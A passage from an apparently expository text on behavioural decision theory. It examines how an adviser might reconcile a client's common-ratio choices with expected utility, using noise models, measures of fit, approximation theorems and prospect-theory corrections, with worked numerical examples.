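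Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that, with suitable errors, an expected-utility maximiser could produce any pair of average valuations. But in the ordinary case just described, the bias makes the effect more likely to appear, so it cannot explain why the 2024 experiment failed to find it. The bias would hide the effect only if the errors in the scaled-down question were less than a quarter as large as those in the first.

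McGranaghan and colleagues also counted how many people named a larger amount in the second question. If errors are symmetric, half of people should do so, whatever the curvature of their utility. The test is invalid if a person's two errors are asymmetrically linked. Echenique and Tserenjigmid show that such errors are possible, but not that people make them. Some indirect evidence suggests that errors are not always symmetric. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues report that patterns incompatible with symmetric noise appeared in about 10% of cases in their own choice data, and in up to 43% in other datasets.

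Echenique and Tserenjigmid prefer to test whether the majority reverses, meaning that more than half take the safe option in the first problem and fewer than half take it in the second. By this test, 41% of the 143 designs show the common-ratio effect and 7% show its reverse. In the choices from the 2024 experiment, both figures are 10%. Part of the difference comes from the choice of lotteries. Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated a person who follows prospect theory facing 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities. Only 383 produced the S1 and R2 pattern, and in all of those the sure payment was within 20% of the gamble's average payment. Experimenters who sample prizes widely will therefore mostly offer problems in which one option is too attractive for the majority to switch.

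The 41% is weaker evidence than it looks, because a group with mixed preferences can reverse its majority choice without anyone violating independence. But a test that allows for every possible mixture has almost no power to detect violations. Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated 10,000 experiments on a chooser who follows prospect theory. A test that allowed for every mixture detected the violation in 3 of them, while the majority test detected it in 9,727.

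The two sides now agree more about the facts. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, collected valuations from 2,102 people over a wider range of lotteries. A common-ratio preference appeared when the scaling factor was small, including near the classic values, which are also the client's, and disappeared at 0.5 and 0.8. This time people named the top prize rather than the safe payment. With the square-root utility of the earlier example, additive noise would make the effect harder to find under this method, so the bias that Echenique and Tserenjigmid describe does not explain the new result either. The two sides still disagree mainly about how far the preference extends beyond small scaling factors.

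Choices and valuations may still differ for reasons other than noise. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues compared the two for the same people in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026). Assuming that tastes and errors both follow normal distributions, they could reject a single stable preference in roughly 80% of 84 groups of data. People tended to look more cautious in choices than in valuations when comparing a sure payment with a one-prize lottery, but there was no consistent difference when both options were one-prize lotteries. Asking the client to choose, rather than to name amounts, would therefore make S1 more likely but not S2. A learner that used only choices would tend to infer a larger conflict than one that used only valuations, and noise alone would not explain the difference.

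### Mistakes that all point the same way

Random errors cancel out over many answers, but errors caused by a problem's difficulty might not, because they can push everyone in the same direction. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, looked for such errors using riskless copies of lotteries, which he calls mirrors. The mirror of a 10% chance of $25 pays 10% of $25, or $2.50, for certain, so attitudes to risk cannot affect its value. Participants misvalued mirrors in much the same ways as they valued lotteries, as though they were weighting probabilities, even though the payments were certain. The people who did this most with mirrors also tended to do it with lotteries. Oprea concluded that much of what economists had taken for risk preference comes from the difficulty of valuing something described in pieces.

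Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity Comment*, reanalysed his data and blamed a confusing design. Three quarters of the participants had made errors on the comprehension questions. Their valuations favoured a plainly worse option 5 to 10 times as often as those of people in earlier studies. In a revised version, Banki and colleagues argue that such noisy answers can produce the apparent anomalies by themselves. For example, random answers on a bounded scale average near its middle, which makes small payments look overvalued and large ones undervalued. Participants who probably understood the task valued mirrors at the amount the mirrors paid, and lotteries roughly as prospect theory predicts.

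Oprea responded that some of the criticisms refute claims he had not made. In a shorter reply, he added that he does not reject prospect theory as a description of behaviour, and that his evidence concerns what the theory describes. For a repair, the participants who understood the task matter more than the dispute over what he claimed. They valued mirrors correctly but departed from expected utility when valuing lotteries, so confusion does not explain everyone's departures. But people who pass comprehension questions may also be better at arithmetic, so their results can't show that the other three quarters were expressing a real attitude to risk.

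An adviser can find out which description fits a client by offering mirrors of the client's own lotteries. The mirror of R1 pays 3,200 for certain. A client who would rather have 3,000 has miscalculated, so the original choice of S1 is weak evidence of the client's attitude to risk. The mirrors of S2 and R2 pay 750 and 800. If the client takes the larger payment in both pairs but still prefers S1 and R2 when the risk is real, difficulty with the arithmetic is unlikely to explain those preferences.

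### Repeating the questions to one person

Most of the problems with groups disappear when one person answers the same question many times. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues designed their eleven repetitions for this purpose and also recorded how long each decision took. People generally decide faster when their preference is stronger, so the times add information to the choices. The test counts how often the person has chosen each option within one second, within two seconds, and so on. If the person has chosen the safe option at least as often as the other at every time limit, and more often at some, then every model in a wide class that reproduces the data must give the safe option the higher utility. The errors in these models must average zero, but their distribution can have any shape and can differ between pairs of lotteries.

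The test established a preference in 89% of cases. It is stricter than counting majorities. One student clearly preferred the sure payment in the original pair, then chose the riskier of the two scaled-down lotteries six times out of eleven. By a majority count, this would be a common-ratio effect, but the response times did not establish which scaled-down lottery the student preferred.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues used three sets of common-ratio lotteries. Among the students whose preferences were settled in both problems, 9%, 12% and 14% preferred the riskier option when the alternative was certain. When the probabilities of winning were scaled down, 61%, 65% and 52% did. So at least 52%, 54% and 37% of these students preferred the safe option when it was certain and the risky option after scaling. The students all attended one university and played for about 20 francs, so the percentages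 may not carry over to an adviser's clients, but they do show that noise is the wrong explanation for many individuals.

The example client's three answers, each given once, settle very little. Suppose further questions show that the client is equally likely to take 3,000 for sure or 4,000 with a probability of about 0.94, which puts v at 0.94, and that the client takes S1 over R1 80% of the time. Under logistic noise, the client then has a 59% chance of choosing S2 over R2, and a 60% chance of choosing the sure 3,000 over a 90% chance of 4,000. The three recorded choices would occur together about one time in five, which is no reason to reject the noise model. R2 is more likely to be the mistake than S1, because the utility gap between S2 and R2 is only 0.035, against 0.14 between S1 and R1. An adviser who accepts this repair overturns the choice of R2, keeps v at 0.94, and takes the 50%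 chance of 3,000 over the 42% chance of 4,000.

Asking the client to choose between S2 and R2 eleven times could show that this repair is wrong. The noise model predicts six or seven choices of S2. Even a client with no preference between the two would choose S2 at most twice only about 3% of the time. If the client chooses S2 that rarely but keeps choosing S1 in the first problem, the adviser should stop calling R2 a mistake. Four or five choices of S2 would be inconclusive.

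The adviser can learn more by varying the chance of winning 4,000 in the second problem until the client picks each option half the time. If the client has one utility function and symmetric noise, this should happen at a chance of 0.25 × 0.94, or about 23.5%. Noise affects how sharply the client's choices change around that point but doesn't move it. A client who balances at 19% has a v of 0.94 in the first problem and 0.76 in the second.

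Repeating a question helps only if the client makes a fresh decision each time. A client who remembers the last answer and copies it will look more certain than they are, so the adviser should ask other questions in between. Some people also vary their answers on purpose because they like a mixture, which an expected-utility maximiser has nothing to gain from doing. A client whose tastes change between sessions can behave like a group of people with different tastes, so that the majority of their answers show a reversal even though their choices on any one day satisfy independence. Comparing the answers session by session would show this. If the reversal holds within each session, an adviser who still wants an expected-utility preference has to choose one on other grounds, for example the one that changes the client's choices least.

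## Finding the closest expected-utility preference

If the client still chooses S1 and R2 after reflection, and repeated questions rule out chance, an adviser can look for the expected-utility preference closest to the client's own. How to measure closeness is open to dispute. Economists have counted the choices that a preference fails to explain, counted the better options that a person passed over, and calculated how far a person's beliefs would have to shift for every choice to make sense. For the example client, these methods give values from 0.80 to 0.94 for v, the utility of 3,000 on a scale where nothing has utility 0 and 4,000 has utility 1.

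### Deleting choices

The simplest measure comes from *Determining All Maximal Data Subsets Consistent with Revealed Preference* (Houtman and Maks, 1985), which studies records of household purchases. A household's purchases are inconsistent if they form a cycle, such as choosing x over y, y over z, and z over x. Houtman and Maks wrote an algorithm that finds the smallest number of purchases whose removal eliminates every cycle. It lists all the sets of that size that work, so the user can see when several answers tie.

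A search for cycles finds no problem with choosing S1 over R1 and R2 over S2, because a person could rank the four lotteries S1, R1, R2, S2. The choices conflict only if the ranking must also follow expected utility. To apply deletion here, we have to count the choices that are inconsistent with each possible value of v.

If S1 and R2 are the only recorded choices, every v other than 0.80 conflicts with exactly one of them, so counting conflicts gives no reason to overturn R2 rather than S1. When v is 0.80, the client is indifferent within both pairs and can choose S1 and R2 without violating any axiom.

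The client's third choice, 3,000 for sure over a 90% chance of 4,000, rules out some of these answers:

| Value of v | S1 over R1 | R2 over S2 | 3,000 over a 90% chance of 4,000 | Deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | No | Yes | No | 2 |
| Exactly 0.80 | Tie | Tie | No | 1 |
| Between 0.80 and 0.90 | Yes | No | No | 2 |
| 0.90 or more | Yes | No | Yes (tie at 0.90) | 1 |

Two answers now tie, and they give opposite advice on the choice between a 50% chance of 3,000 and a 42% chance of 4,000.

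We explain two choices by declaring the client indifferent because, if ties didn't count, there would be no closest function. A v of 0.8001 explains S1 and narrowly misses R2, and we could always make the miss smaller without reaching zero. Apesteguia and Ballester, whose own measure comes next, point out, however, that unrestricted indifference would make the exercise empty, because a person who is indifferent between everything can choose anything.

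In *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation*, Chen, Lanier and Quah (2024) show that this kind of problem is common. They prove that, for consumers with any continuous, increasing utility function, no measure of fit can be both accurate (zero only for consistent data) and continuous (barely changed by a tiny change in the data). Most of the standard measures also have no best-fitting function in that setting, though deletion is an exception. Neither problem arises for expected utility with a concave utility function, provided that a tie counts as consistent. If ties count, S1 and R2 alone are consistent with expected utility at v = 0.80, so the adviser has nothing to repair until the third choice is included.

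### Counting the options passed over

Deletion counts every unexplained choice as one error, whether the person picked the second-best of ten options or the worst. Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, instead count how many available options a candidate preference ranks above the chosen one. Each of these options would have to swap places with the chosen one for the preference to explain the choice. They add up the swaps over all the choices, weighting each choice by how often it occurs, and look for the preference with the smallest total.

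They applied the measure to an earlier experiment in which 128 children and young adults chose between bundles of two goods. Among inconsistent participants, the swap and deletion scores had a rank correlation of 0.97, but the two scores sometimes ranked individuals differently. One participant's choices needed two deletions or five swaps to become consistent, while another's needed three deletions or three swaps.

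In an online appendix, Apesteguia and Ballester restrict the search to expected-utility preferences and give an example structured like the common-ratio problem. In the notation used here, 40% of the observations are choices of S1 over R1, 30% are choices of R1 from a menu of S1, R1 and R2, and 30% are choices of R2 over S2. Without the restriction, the best ranking is S1, R1, R2, S2, with a score of 0.3. An expected-utility preference must rank S1 and R1 the same way as S2 and R2, and the best one puts R1 above S1, with a score of 0.4. The choices of R2 over S2 therefore help reverse the ranking of S1 and R1, although neither was available when the person made those choices.

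When every menu has two options, correcting a wrong choice takes exactly one swap, so swapping and deleting give the same answer and S1 and R2 remain tied. A longer menu can break the tie. Suppose the client chooses the sure 3,000 from a menu that also contains an 80% and a 90% chance of 4,000, and separately chooses R2 over S2. If v is below 0.80, both gambles are better than the sure 3,000, which makes two swaps. If v is above 0.90, the only swap is between R2 and S2, so the adviser should overturn the choice of R2.

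But this result depends on the menus, which the adviser chose. If the second menu had also contained a 24% chance of 3,000, a v above 0.90 would rank two options above R2, and the scores would be tied again. A designer could therefore protect either choice by adding inferior options to the menu it was made from.

A better argument for swaps than the count itself is Apesteguia and Ballester's proof that the method recovers a person's true preference if, for any two options, the person chooses the better one at least as often as the worse one across the menus that contain both. Several models of error satisfy this condition, including one that adds the same kind of random error to the value of every option. The condition can fail when people overlook options, because a good option that often goes unnoticed may be chosen less than a poor one. Lu and Netzer extended the result to infinite sets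 of options, including choice under uncertainty, and again found that it holds for some models of behaviour and not for others.

The theorem doesn't support an expected-utility repair for a client who reliably chooses S1 and R2. If the client takes S1 nine times in ten and R2 nine times in ten, the preference it recovers ranks S1 above R1 and R2 above S2, which violates independence. Restricting the search to expected-utility preferences rules out this ranking, and the adviser needs a reason other than the theorem for that restriction.

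### Changing beliefs, prices or utilities

*Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization* (Echenique, Imai and Saito, 2021) leaves every choice unchanged and hypothetically adjusts the person's circumstances until all the choices are consistent with expected utility. The method suits experiments in which people divide a budget between two accounts, only one of which will pay out. Let μ₁ and μ₂ be the probabilities that accounts 1 and 2 pay out, p₁ and p₂ the prices of a point in each account, and x₁ and x₂ the points the person buys in each.

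One more unit of money spent on account 1 buys 1/p₁ points there. Each of those points adds μ₁u′(x₁) to expected utility, where u′ is the extra utility from one more point. If the person could gain by moving money from one account to the other, the division was not the best one. So at the best division the last unit of money must add the same amount in both accounts:

μ₁u′(x₁)/p₁ = μ₂u′(x₂)/p₂

Rearranging gives the first-order condition,

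μ₁u′(x₁) / μ₂u′(x₂) = p₁/p₂

Each extra point gives a risk-averse person no more utility than the one before. So if the two accounts are equally likely to pay, that person should never buy more points in the more expensive account than in the cheaper one.

Suppose someone does. Account 1 costs 1.5 times as much as account 2, both are equally likely to pay, and the person buys 60 points in account 1 and 40 in account 2. The left side of the condition is then at most 1, but the right side is 1.5. We can close the gap in three ways:

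- Beliefs: the person acts as if account 1 had a 60% chance of paying, which makes it 1.5 times as likely as account 2.
- Prices: the person acts as if the two accounts cost the same.
- Utilities: the person values money from account 1 at 1.5 times its usual utility.

Each change puts the same factor of 1.5 into the same equation. A change to beliefs or utilities multiplies the left side by this factor, and a change to prices divides the right side by it. Echenique and colleagues use this to prove that the three methods always agree. They allow each ratio to change by any factor between 1/(1 + e) and 1 + e. The reciprocal of any factor in this range is also in the range, so the smallest e that explains the data is the same for all three methods. It is 0.5 in this example and zero for someone who follows expected utility exactly.

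They calculated e for three large online experiments, one with Dutch participants and two with Americans. Each person divided 25 budgets between two equally likely accounts. The averages leave out five people whose choices fitted expected utility exactly.

| Experiment | People | Mean e | Median e | Highest share for whom a test rejected expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, 2014 | 1,182 | 3.03 | 2.73 | 30% |
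| United States, 2016 | 1,119 | 2.49 | 2.53 | 11% |
| United States, 2019 | 1,423 | 2.49 | 2.09 | 21% |

An e of 2.5 is large, because it means that in at least one question the person acted as if one side of a fair coin were 3.5 times as likely as the other, or about 78% against 22%. People whose purchases contained no cycles had scores as varied as everyone else's, so this ordinary kind of consistency is little evidence that a person follows expected utility. Younger people, employed people and people who did better on cognitive tests tended to have lower scores.

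However, the score reflects a person's worst choice rather than their typical one. In the 2016 experiment, 172 people had the same e, 3.59, because of a single budget in which one account cost 4.6 times as much as the other. Dropping each person's one or two worst choices did not change the general pattern of correlations.

The last column comes from a test of whether misread prices could explain people's departures from expected utility. The test rejected expected utility for only a minority of people in every experiment, even under the assumptions that produced the most rejections. Echenique and colleagues warn that the results depend heavily on how large the misreadings might plausibly be. Assuming smaller misreadings would produce more rejections.

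Changing beliefs also works for the example client, even though the client chooses between pairs of lotteries rather than along a budget line. A client with v = 0.80 needs no change to explain S1 and R2, because both pairs are ties. The third choice, 3,000 for sure over a 90% chance of 4,000, does require a change. To make it, the client has to act as if the odds of winning were no better than v/(1 − v), when they are really 9 to 1. To prefer R2 to S2, the client has to act as if the odds of a win among the 25 tickets on which S2 pays were at least v/(1 − v), when they are really 4 to 1. The smallest change that satisfies both conditions sets v/(1 − v) at 6. It lowers 9 to 6 and raises 4 to 6, a factor of 1.5 each time, so e is 0.5 and v is 6/7, or about 0.86.

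This answer lies between the two that tied under deletion. With a v of 0.86 and the correct probabilities, the client prefers S2 to R2 and a 90% chance of 4,000 to a sure 3,000. The repair therefore overturns two of the three choices, whereas deletion overturned one. Changing beliefs spreads a small misfit over several choices, so it suits an adviser who thinks the client misjudges every probability a little, while deletion suits one who suspects a single bad answer among good ones.

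### When an axiom almost holds

All of these methods start from a finite list of choices. Chambers and Echenique instead start from a complete preference over lotteries and prove that if it comes close to satisfying an axiom, some expected-utility function is close to it.

They illustrate the idea with someone who follows cumulative prospect theory, a later version of Kahneman and Tversky's theory in which people transform probabilities before using them as weights. This person's utility for an amount is the amount raised to the power 0.54, and chances of 20%, 25% and 80% get weights of about 0.251, 0.291 and 0.700. If 4,000 has a utility of 1, 3,000 has a utility of 0.856. The person therefore chooses S1 over R1 (0.856 against 0.700) and R2 over S2 (0.251 against 0.249).

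Raising the weight of S1 in the mixture that makes up S2 from 0.25 to 0.27 gives a lottery with a value of 0.262, which the person prefers to R2. The choices then no longer show the Allais pattern. By the same formula, an increase of 0.003 would also have been enough, because S2 and R2 were almost tied.

Removing one conflict does not show that the whole preference is near expected utility. For that Chambers and Echenique need a common scale. Call the chance of the best prize that a person finds exactly as good as a lottery the lottery's matching chance. The example client's matching chance for 3,000 is about 0.94, since the client is indifferent between 3,000 for sure and a 94% chance of 4,000. Their theorem assumes that the preference satisfies four axioms:

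- Continuous weak order: the preference is complete, transitive and continuous.
- Extremality: the best and worst lotteries are sure prizes.
- Monotonicity: between two lotteries that pay only the best or the worst prize, the one with the greater chance of the best is better.
- ε-reduction of compound lotteries: if two lotteries have matching chances α₀ and α₁, and mixing them with weights λ and 1 − λ gives a lottery with matching chance α, then α differs from λα₀ + (1 − λ)α₁ by less than ε.

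The fourth axiom compares the worth of a mixture with the average worth of its parts, so despite its name, it covers more than whether people see through a two-stage lottery. A preference that satisfied it with no error would satisfy independence. An experimenter can measure ε by asking subjects for matching chances.

The theorem states that there is a utility function u that represents the person's actual preference, and an expected-utility function ℓ that agrees with u on every sure prize, such that for any lottery L with n possible outcomes, where n is at least 2,

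|u(L) − ℓ(L)| < (n − 1)ε

Both functions run from 0 for the worst prize to 1 for the best. Without this fixed scale, we could make the distance any size by rescaling u.

In the proof, u(L) is the matching chance of L, and ℓ(L) is the average of the matching chances of L's prizes, weighted by their probabilities. If L has two possible outcomes, it is a mixture of two sure prizes, so the fourth axiom puts u(L) within ε of ℓ(L). If L has three, it is a mixture of one prize with a lottery over the other two. Splitting off the first prize adds an error of less than ε, and the remaining two-outcome lottery adds less than another ε, so u(L) is within 2ε of ℓ(L). Each further outcome requires one more split and raises the bound by ε.

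Conversely, if the actual utility and an expected-utility function agree on the sure prizes and differ by less than ε everywhere, the preference satisfies the fourth axiom with an error below 4ε. The factor is 4 because each lottery is compared with its matching gamble, and both the lottery and the gamble can introduce an error. If u is the matching chance itself, the gamble has no error and the factor falls to 2.

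Chambers and Echenique prove a similar result for a relaxed version of independence. If a person is indifferent between two lotteries, they must still be indifferent after each is mixed with a third, but the weight in one of the mixtures may change by up to ε. The bound on the distance is weaker, at ε times the square of the number of possible prizes. With three prizes, it is 9ε instead of 2ε. Whether this version has a converse is an open question.

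### The client's v of 0.94

The proof also shows how to repair the client's preferences. The adviser asks the client for the matching chance of each sure prize and uses the answers as utilities. The client's three prizes are nothing, 3,000 and 4,000, so the adviser only needs to ask about 3,000. The prospect-theory formula above gives a matching chance of 0.937, which agrees with the client's answer of about 0.94, so we can use the formula to fill in the client's other preferences.

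With v at 0.937, S1 has an expected utility of 0.937, compared with 0.80 for R1, and S2 has 0.234, compared with 0.20 for R2. The repair keeps the client's preferences for S1 over R1 and for a sure 3,000 over a 90% chance of 4,000, but it reverses the preference for R2 over S2. The next table compares this expected-utility function with the client's matching chances.

| Lottery | Client's matching chance | Expected utility with v = 0.937 | Gap |
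|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 for sure (S1) | 0.937 | 0.937 | 0 |
| 3,000 with probability 0.70 | 0.582 | 0.656 | 0.07 |
| 3,000 with probability 0.50 | 0.403 | 0.468 | 0.07 |
| 3,000 with probability 0.25 (S2) | 0.198 | 0.234 | 0.04 |
| 4,000 with probability 0.80 (R1) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 4,000 with probability 0.20 (R2) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

The theorem's function, with a v of 0.94, is the only expected-utility function that matches the client on every sure prize, but it isn't the nearest one. Lowering v to about 0.89 slightly undervalues the sure 3,000 but reduces the largest gap from 0.074 to just under 0.05. It would still change R2 to S2, and it would also overturn the client's narrow preference for a sure 3,000 over a 90% chance of 4,000. By choosing 0.94 to match the sure prizes, the adviser is in effect following the crude rule of trusting any choice that involves a sure thing, but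 knows how far the result can stray from the client's other preferences.

Closeness gives some reason to overturn R2 rather than S1. A function that keeps R2 needs a v of 0.80 or less, so it undervalues S1, the sure 3,000, by at least 0.137, nearly twice the largest gap in the table. But this comparison depends on measuring gaps in absolute terms. An error in v changes the value of S2 by only a quarter as much as the value of S1, because S2 pays a quarter of the time. As a share of what each lottery is worth to the client, a v of 0.80 undervalues S1 by about 15%, and a v of 0.937 overvalues S2 by about 18%. An adviser who cared about proportional errors would therefore have a slight reason to keep R2.

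### Whether close is close enough

For a typical prospect-theory chooser, Chambers and Echenique plot the difference between the weighted and actual probabilities of winning the best prize. They describe the two as quite close because they differ by at most 0.1. This difference isn't quite the distance in their theorem. On the scale of matching chances, the two functions agree exactly about any lottery that pays only the best or the worst prize. For the example client, the largest gap on that scale is 0.074, which occurs when the chance of winning 3,000 is roughly 70%.

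Both errors are too large for the function to settle the client's choices. With v at 0.937, S2 is better than R2 by only 0.034. A function that may be wrong by 0.074, let alone 0.1, can easily misorder two lotteries this close, and here it reverses the client's own ranking.

If two functions never differ by more than δ, choosing by one loses at most 2δ on the scale of the other, because at worst it overvalues the chosen option by δ and undervalues the alternative by δ. The client loses far less than that when the repair reverses the choice from R2 to S2. The client's matching chances for the two lotteries are 0.200 and 0.198, so the repair takes away the equivalent of a 0.2% chance of winning 4,000, a loss few clients would object to.

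The client might object to some of the advice based on the repaired preference. It ranks a 50% chance of 3,000 above a 42% chance of 4,000, but this client would prefer the chance of 4,000, and following the advice is equivalent to losing a 1.7% chance of winning that amount. The loss is larger in the middle of the range. The repaired preference ranks a 70% chance of 3,000 above a 62% chance of 4,000 (0.656 against 0.62), although the client values the chance of 3,000 at only 0.582. Choosing it is equivalent to losing almost a 4% chance of 4,000, and it lowers the average payment from 2,480 to 2,100.

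An adviser can use that last pair to check the repair, because the repaired preference and the client's own preference favor opposite options by similar amounts. If the client keeps choosing the 62% chance of 4,000, a v of 0.94 is too high for lotteries of this kind. The client may care so much about certainty that the answer about a sure 3,000 overstates the value of the money. If so, the adviser would do better to estimate how the client weights probabilities and remove that effect before calculating v.

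## Estimating probability weighting and removing it

Expected utility theory explains the client's answer about a sure 3,000 entirely by how much the client values the money. Other models also account for how much weight the client gives to a small chance of getting nothing. An adviser can use these models to estimate the utility function and the probability weighting separately, discard the weighting, and maximise the expected value of the utility function. Unlike the search for the closest preference, this repair starts from a theory of why the client violates independence. It also needs more data than the client has given so far.

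### Weighting probabilities by rank

A weighting function w turns each probability into a weight, with w(0) = 0 and w(1) = 1. If getting nothing has a utility of zero, a lottery that pays x with probability p and otherwise nothing is worth w(p)u(x), where u(x) is the utility of x.

Lotteries with many prizes are harder. Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 theory weights each probability separately, so the weights need not add up to one. If a 10% chance has a weight of 0.16, ten slightly different prizes with a 10% chance each have a total weight of 1.6. Someone who valued lotteries this way could prefer a lottery whose ten possible prizes are all just under 1,000 to getting 1,000 for sure.

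The economist John Quiggin solved this problem in the early 1980s with rank-dependent utility. List the outcomes from the best, x₁, to the worst, xₙ. The weight of an outcome is the weighted chance of doing at least that well, minus the weighted chance of doing better:

RDU(L) = w(p₁)u(x₁) + [w(p₁ + p₂) − w(p₁)]u(x₂) + … + [1 − w(p₁ + … + pₙ₋₁)]u(xₙ)

These weights always add up to one, and if w(p) = p, the formula is ordinary expected utility. Buchak defends the same formula as an account of rational choice, but the repair treats w as a distortion.

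Tversky and Kahneman adopted rank-dependent weights in their revised theory of 1992 and estimated them with the function

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

When γ is 1, the weights equal the probabilities. Their median estimate for gains was 0.61, which overweights small probabilities and underweights moderate and large ones. Later studies found similar medians, but individual estimates vary widely in all of them, as Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2007) point out in *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement Under Risk*.

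In the common-ratio problem, the client chooses S1 if v > w(0.80), and R2 if w(0.20) > w(0.25)v. Both are true when

w(0.80) < v < w(0.20)/w(0.25)

Under expected utility, both ends of this range are 0.80, so no v fits. Under the prospect-theory formula used earlier for the client, with γ = 0.74, the range runs from 0.700 to 0.863 and includes the client's v of 0.856. Reducing a certain win to an 80% chance lowers its weight by 30%, but reducing a 25% chance to 20%, the same proportional cut, lowers its weight by only 14%.

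In Allais's own problem, B has three outcomes, so the ranking matters. Let m be the utility of 1 million on a scale where nothing is 0 and 5 million is 1. The person prefers A to B if m > w(0.10) + [w(0.99) − w(0.10)]m, and D to C if w(0.10) > w(0.11)m. Some value of m satisfies both conditions only if

1 − w(0.99) > w(0.11) − w(0.10)

In other words, going from a 99% chance to certainty must add more weight than going from 10% to 11%. When γ is 0.74, the first step adds 0.041 and the second adds 0.010. At that value, anyone whose m is between about 0.80 and 0.94 chooses A and D.

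### Losses and the reference point

Prospect theory also assumes that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, often what they already have. Losses have their own weighting function, for which Tversky and Kahneman found a median γ of 0.69. The value of a loss is also multiplied by a loss-aversion factor, λ, which had a median of 2.25.

A change in reference point can change a person's answer even when the options stay the same. Health economists often ask what chance of full health, with death as the alternative, is as good as living with some illness for certain. This chance is the probability equivalent of the illness, and under expected utility it is also the illness's utility. They can instead fix the chance and ask which sure outcome is equally good. That outcome is the certainty equivalent. Hershey and Schoemaker (1985), in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence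 Methods in Utility Measurement*, tested consistency by using a person's answer to one kind of question to set up the other.

Suppose the client is asked what chance of 4,000 is as good as a sure 3,000, and answers 94%. If the client is then asked what sure payment is as good as a 94% chance of 4,000, the answer should be 3,000. People usually name a larger payment, as if they were more cautious when adjusting the chance than when adjusting the payment. Probability weighting alone can't explain this, because the same weight, w(0.94), applies to both questions. Loss aversion can explain it, because the 3,000 stays fixed in the first question and the client may come to see it as something to lose.

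Such gaps can be large. Health economists, including Oliver (2003) in *The internal consistency of the standard gamble*, have found that procedures that should agree under expected utility give systematically different answers. In a case that Bleichrodt and colleagues cite, the utility of one health state ranged from 0.48 to 0.80 depending on the procedure.

### The correction proposed in 2001

Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*, proposed using prospect theory to measure utility and expected utility to give advice. The analyst fits prospect theory to the person's answers, then removes loss aversion by setting λ to 1 and probability weighting by setting both values of γ to 1. The analyst then maximises expected utility using the fitted utility function.

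For a probability equivalent, the correction takes one equation. Give the worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1, and let u be the unknown utility of the sure outcome, which is also the reference point. Winning the gamble is a gain of 1 − u and losing it is a loss of u. If the person is indifferent at a chance of p,

u = u + w⁺(p)(1 − u) − λw⁻(1 − p)u

where w⁺ and w⁻ are the weighting functions for gains and losses. The u on each side cancels, and rearranging gives

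u = w⁺(p) / [w⁺(p) + λw⁻(1 − p)]

Without weighting or loss aversion, the corrected utility is p. With the 1992 medians, a stated chance of 0.90 has a w⁺ of 0.712, and the remaining 0.10 has a w⁻ of 0.170. The corrected utility is then 0.712/(0.712 + 2.25 × 0.170), or 0.65. Loss aversion alone would lower 0.90 to 0.80, and weighting alone would lower it to 0.81.

The certainty equivalent needs a smaller correction. If the person sees every outcome as a gain over the worst one, the utility of the sure outcome is w⁺(p), so a chance of 0.90 gives a utility of 0.71.

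Bleichrodt and colleagues compared the two kinds of question in an experiment on health outcomes, analysing five answers of each kind from each of 48 people. The two sets of utilities disagreed systematically when calculated by expected utility, and the correction removed the discrepancy. This is good evidence that loss aversion and weighting caused the disagreement, but weaker evidence that the corrected utilities are right, since two methods can agree on a wrong number and, as Bleichrodt and colleagues concede in the 2001 paper, utility has no gold standard.

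The formula with the 1992 medians converts the client's 0.94 into a v of 0.73. Someone who cared only about the average payment would have a v of 0.75. The correction therefore turns a client who rejected a 90% chance of 4,000 for a sure 3,000 into one who mildly likes risk. That seems too large a change to make based on other people's medians.

### The client under two sets of estimates

If the adviser doubts that the client thought of the 3,000 as something to lose, the adviser can fit rank-dependent utility alone. The utility of an amount is then the amount raised to some power, and the adviser has to estimate that power and γ. The table compares the two values used so far with Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 medians.

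| | Power 0.54, γ = 0.74 | Power 0.88, γ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted value of S1 and R1 | 0.856 and 0.700 | 0.776 and 0.607 |
| Weighted value of S2 and R2 | 0.249 and 0.251 | 0.226 and 0.261 |
| Chance of 4,000 as good as a sure 3,000 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| v after removing the weights | 0.856 | 0.776 |
| Repaired choice, first problem | S1 | R1 |
| Repaired choice, second problem | S2 | R2 |
| Sure 3,000 or 90% chance of 4,000 | The 90% chance | The 90% chance |
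| 50% chance of 3,000 or 42% chance of 4,000 | The 50% chance | The 42% chance |

Both pairs reproduce the client's three choices and the indifference at 0.94, but the first leads the adviser to overturn R2 and the second to overturn S1. They also give opposite advice on the two lotteries the client has never considered. The advice differs because the client's answers fit both a strongly curved utility with mild weighting and a nearly straight utility with strong weighting, and the repair keeps only the utility.

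Both repairs overturn the third choice. Once the adviser removes the weights, a 90% chance of 4,000 is worth 0.90 and the sure 3,000 is worth at most 0.86. But the first repair also corrects some of the advice the client would have disliked under a v of 0.937. A 70% chance of 3,000 is now worth 0.60, so the adviser takes a 62% chance of 4,000 instead, as the client would.

The adviser can tell the two sets of estimates apart by also asking what chance of 4,000 the client finds as good as S2, the 25% chance of 3,000. A client described by the first column answers about 20%, and one described by the second about 15%. With this weighting function and the client's 0.94, the dividing line is at about 16%. If the answer is higher, v is above 0.80 and the repair overturns R2; if it is lower, the repair overturns S1. An adviser who found this balance point when testing for random error already has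 the answer.

The choice of formula also matters. Prelec, in *The Probability Weighting Function*, proposed w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^a), which has a similar shape. Fitted to the answers of 94% and 20%, it gives a v of 0.86, almost the same as before. Fitted to 94% and 15%, it gives 0.80 instead of 0.78, which leaves the client indifferent between S1 and R1. Van de Kuilen and Wakker (2009), in *The Midweight Method to Measure Attitudes towards Risk and Ambiguity*, measure the weights without assuming a formula, by finding midpoints on the weighting scale. Their method requires more questions, but it may be necessary for a client whose answers fall near the dividing line.

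### Tests of the correction

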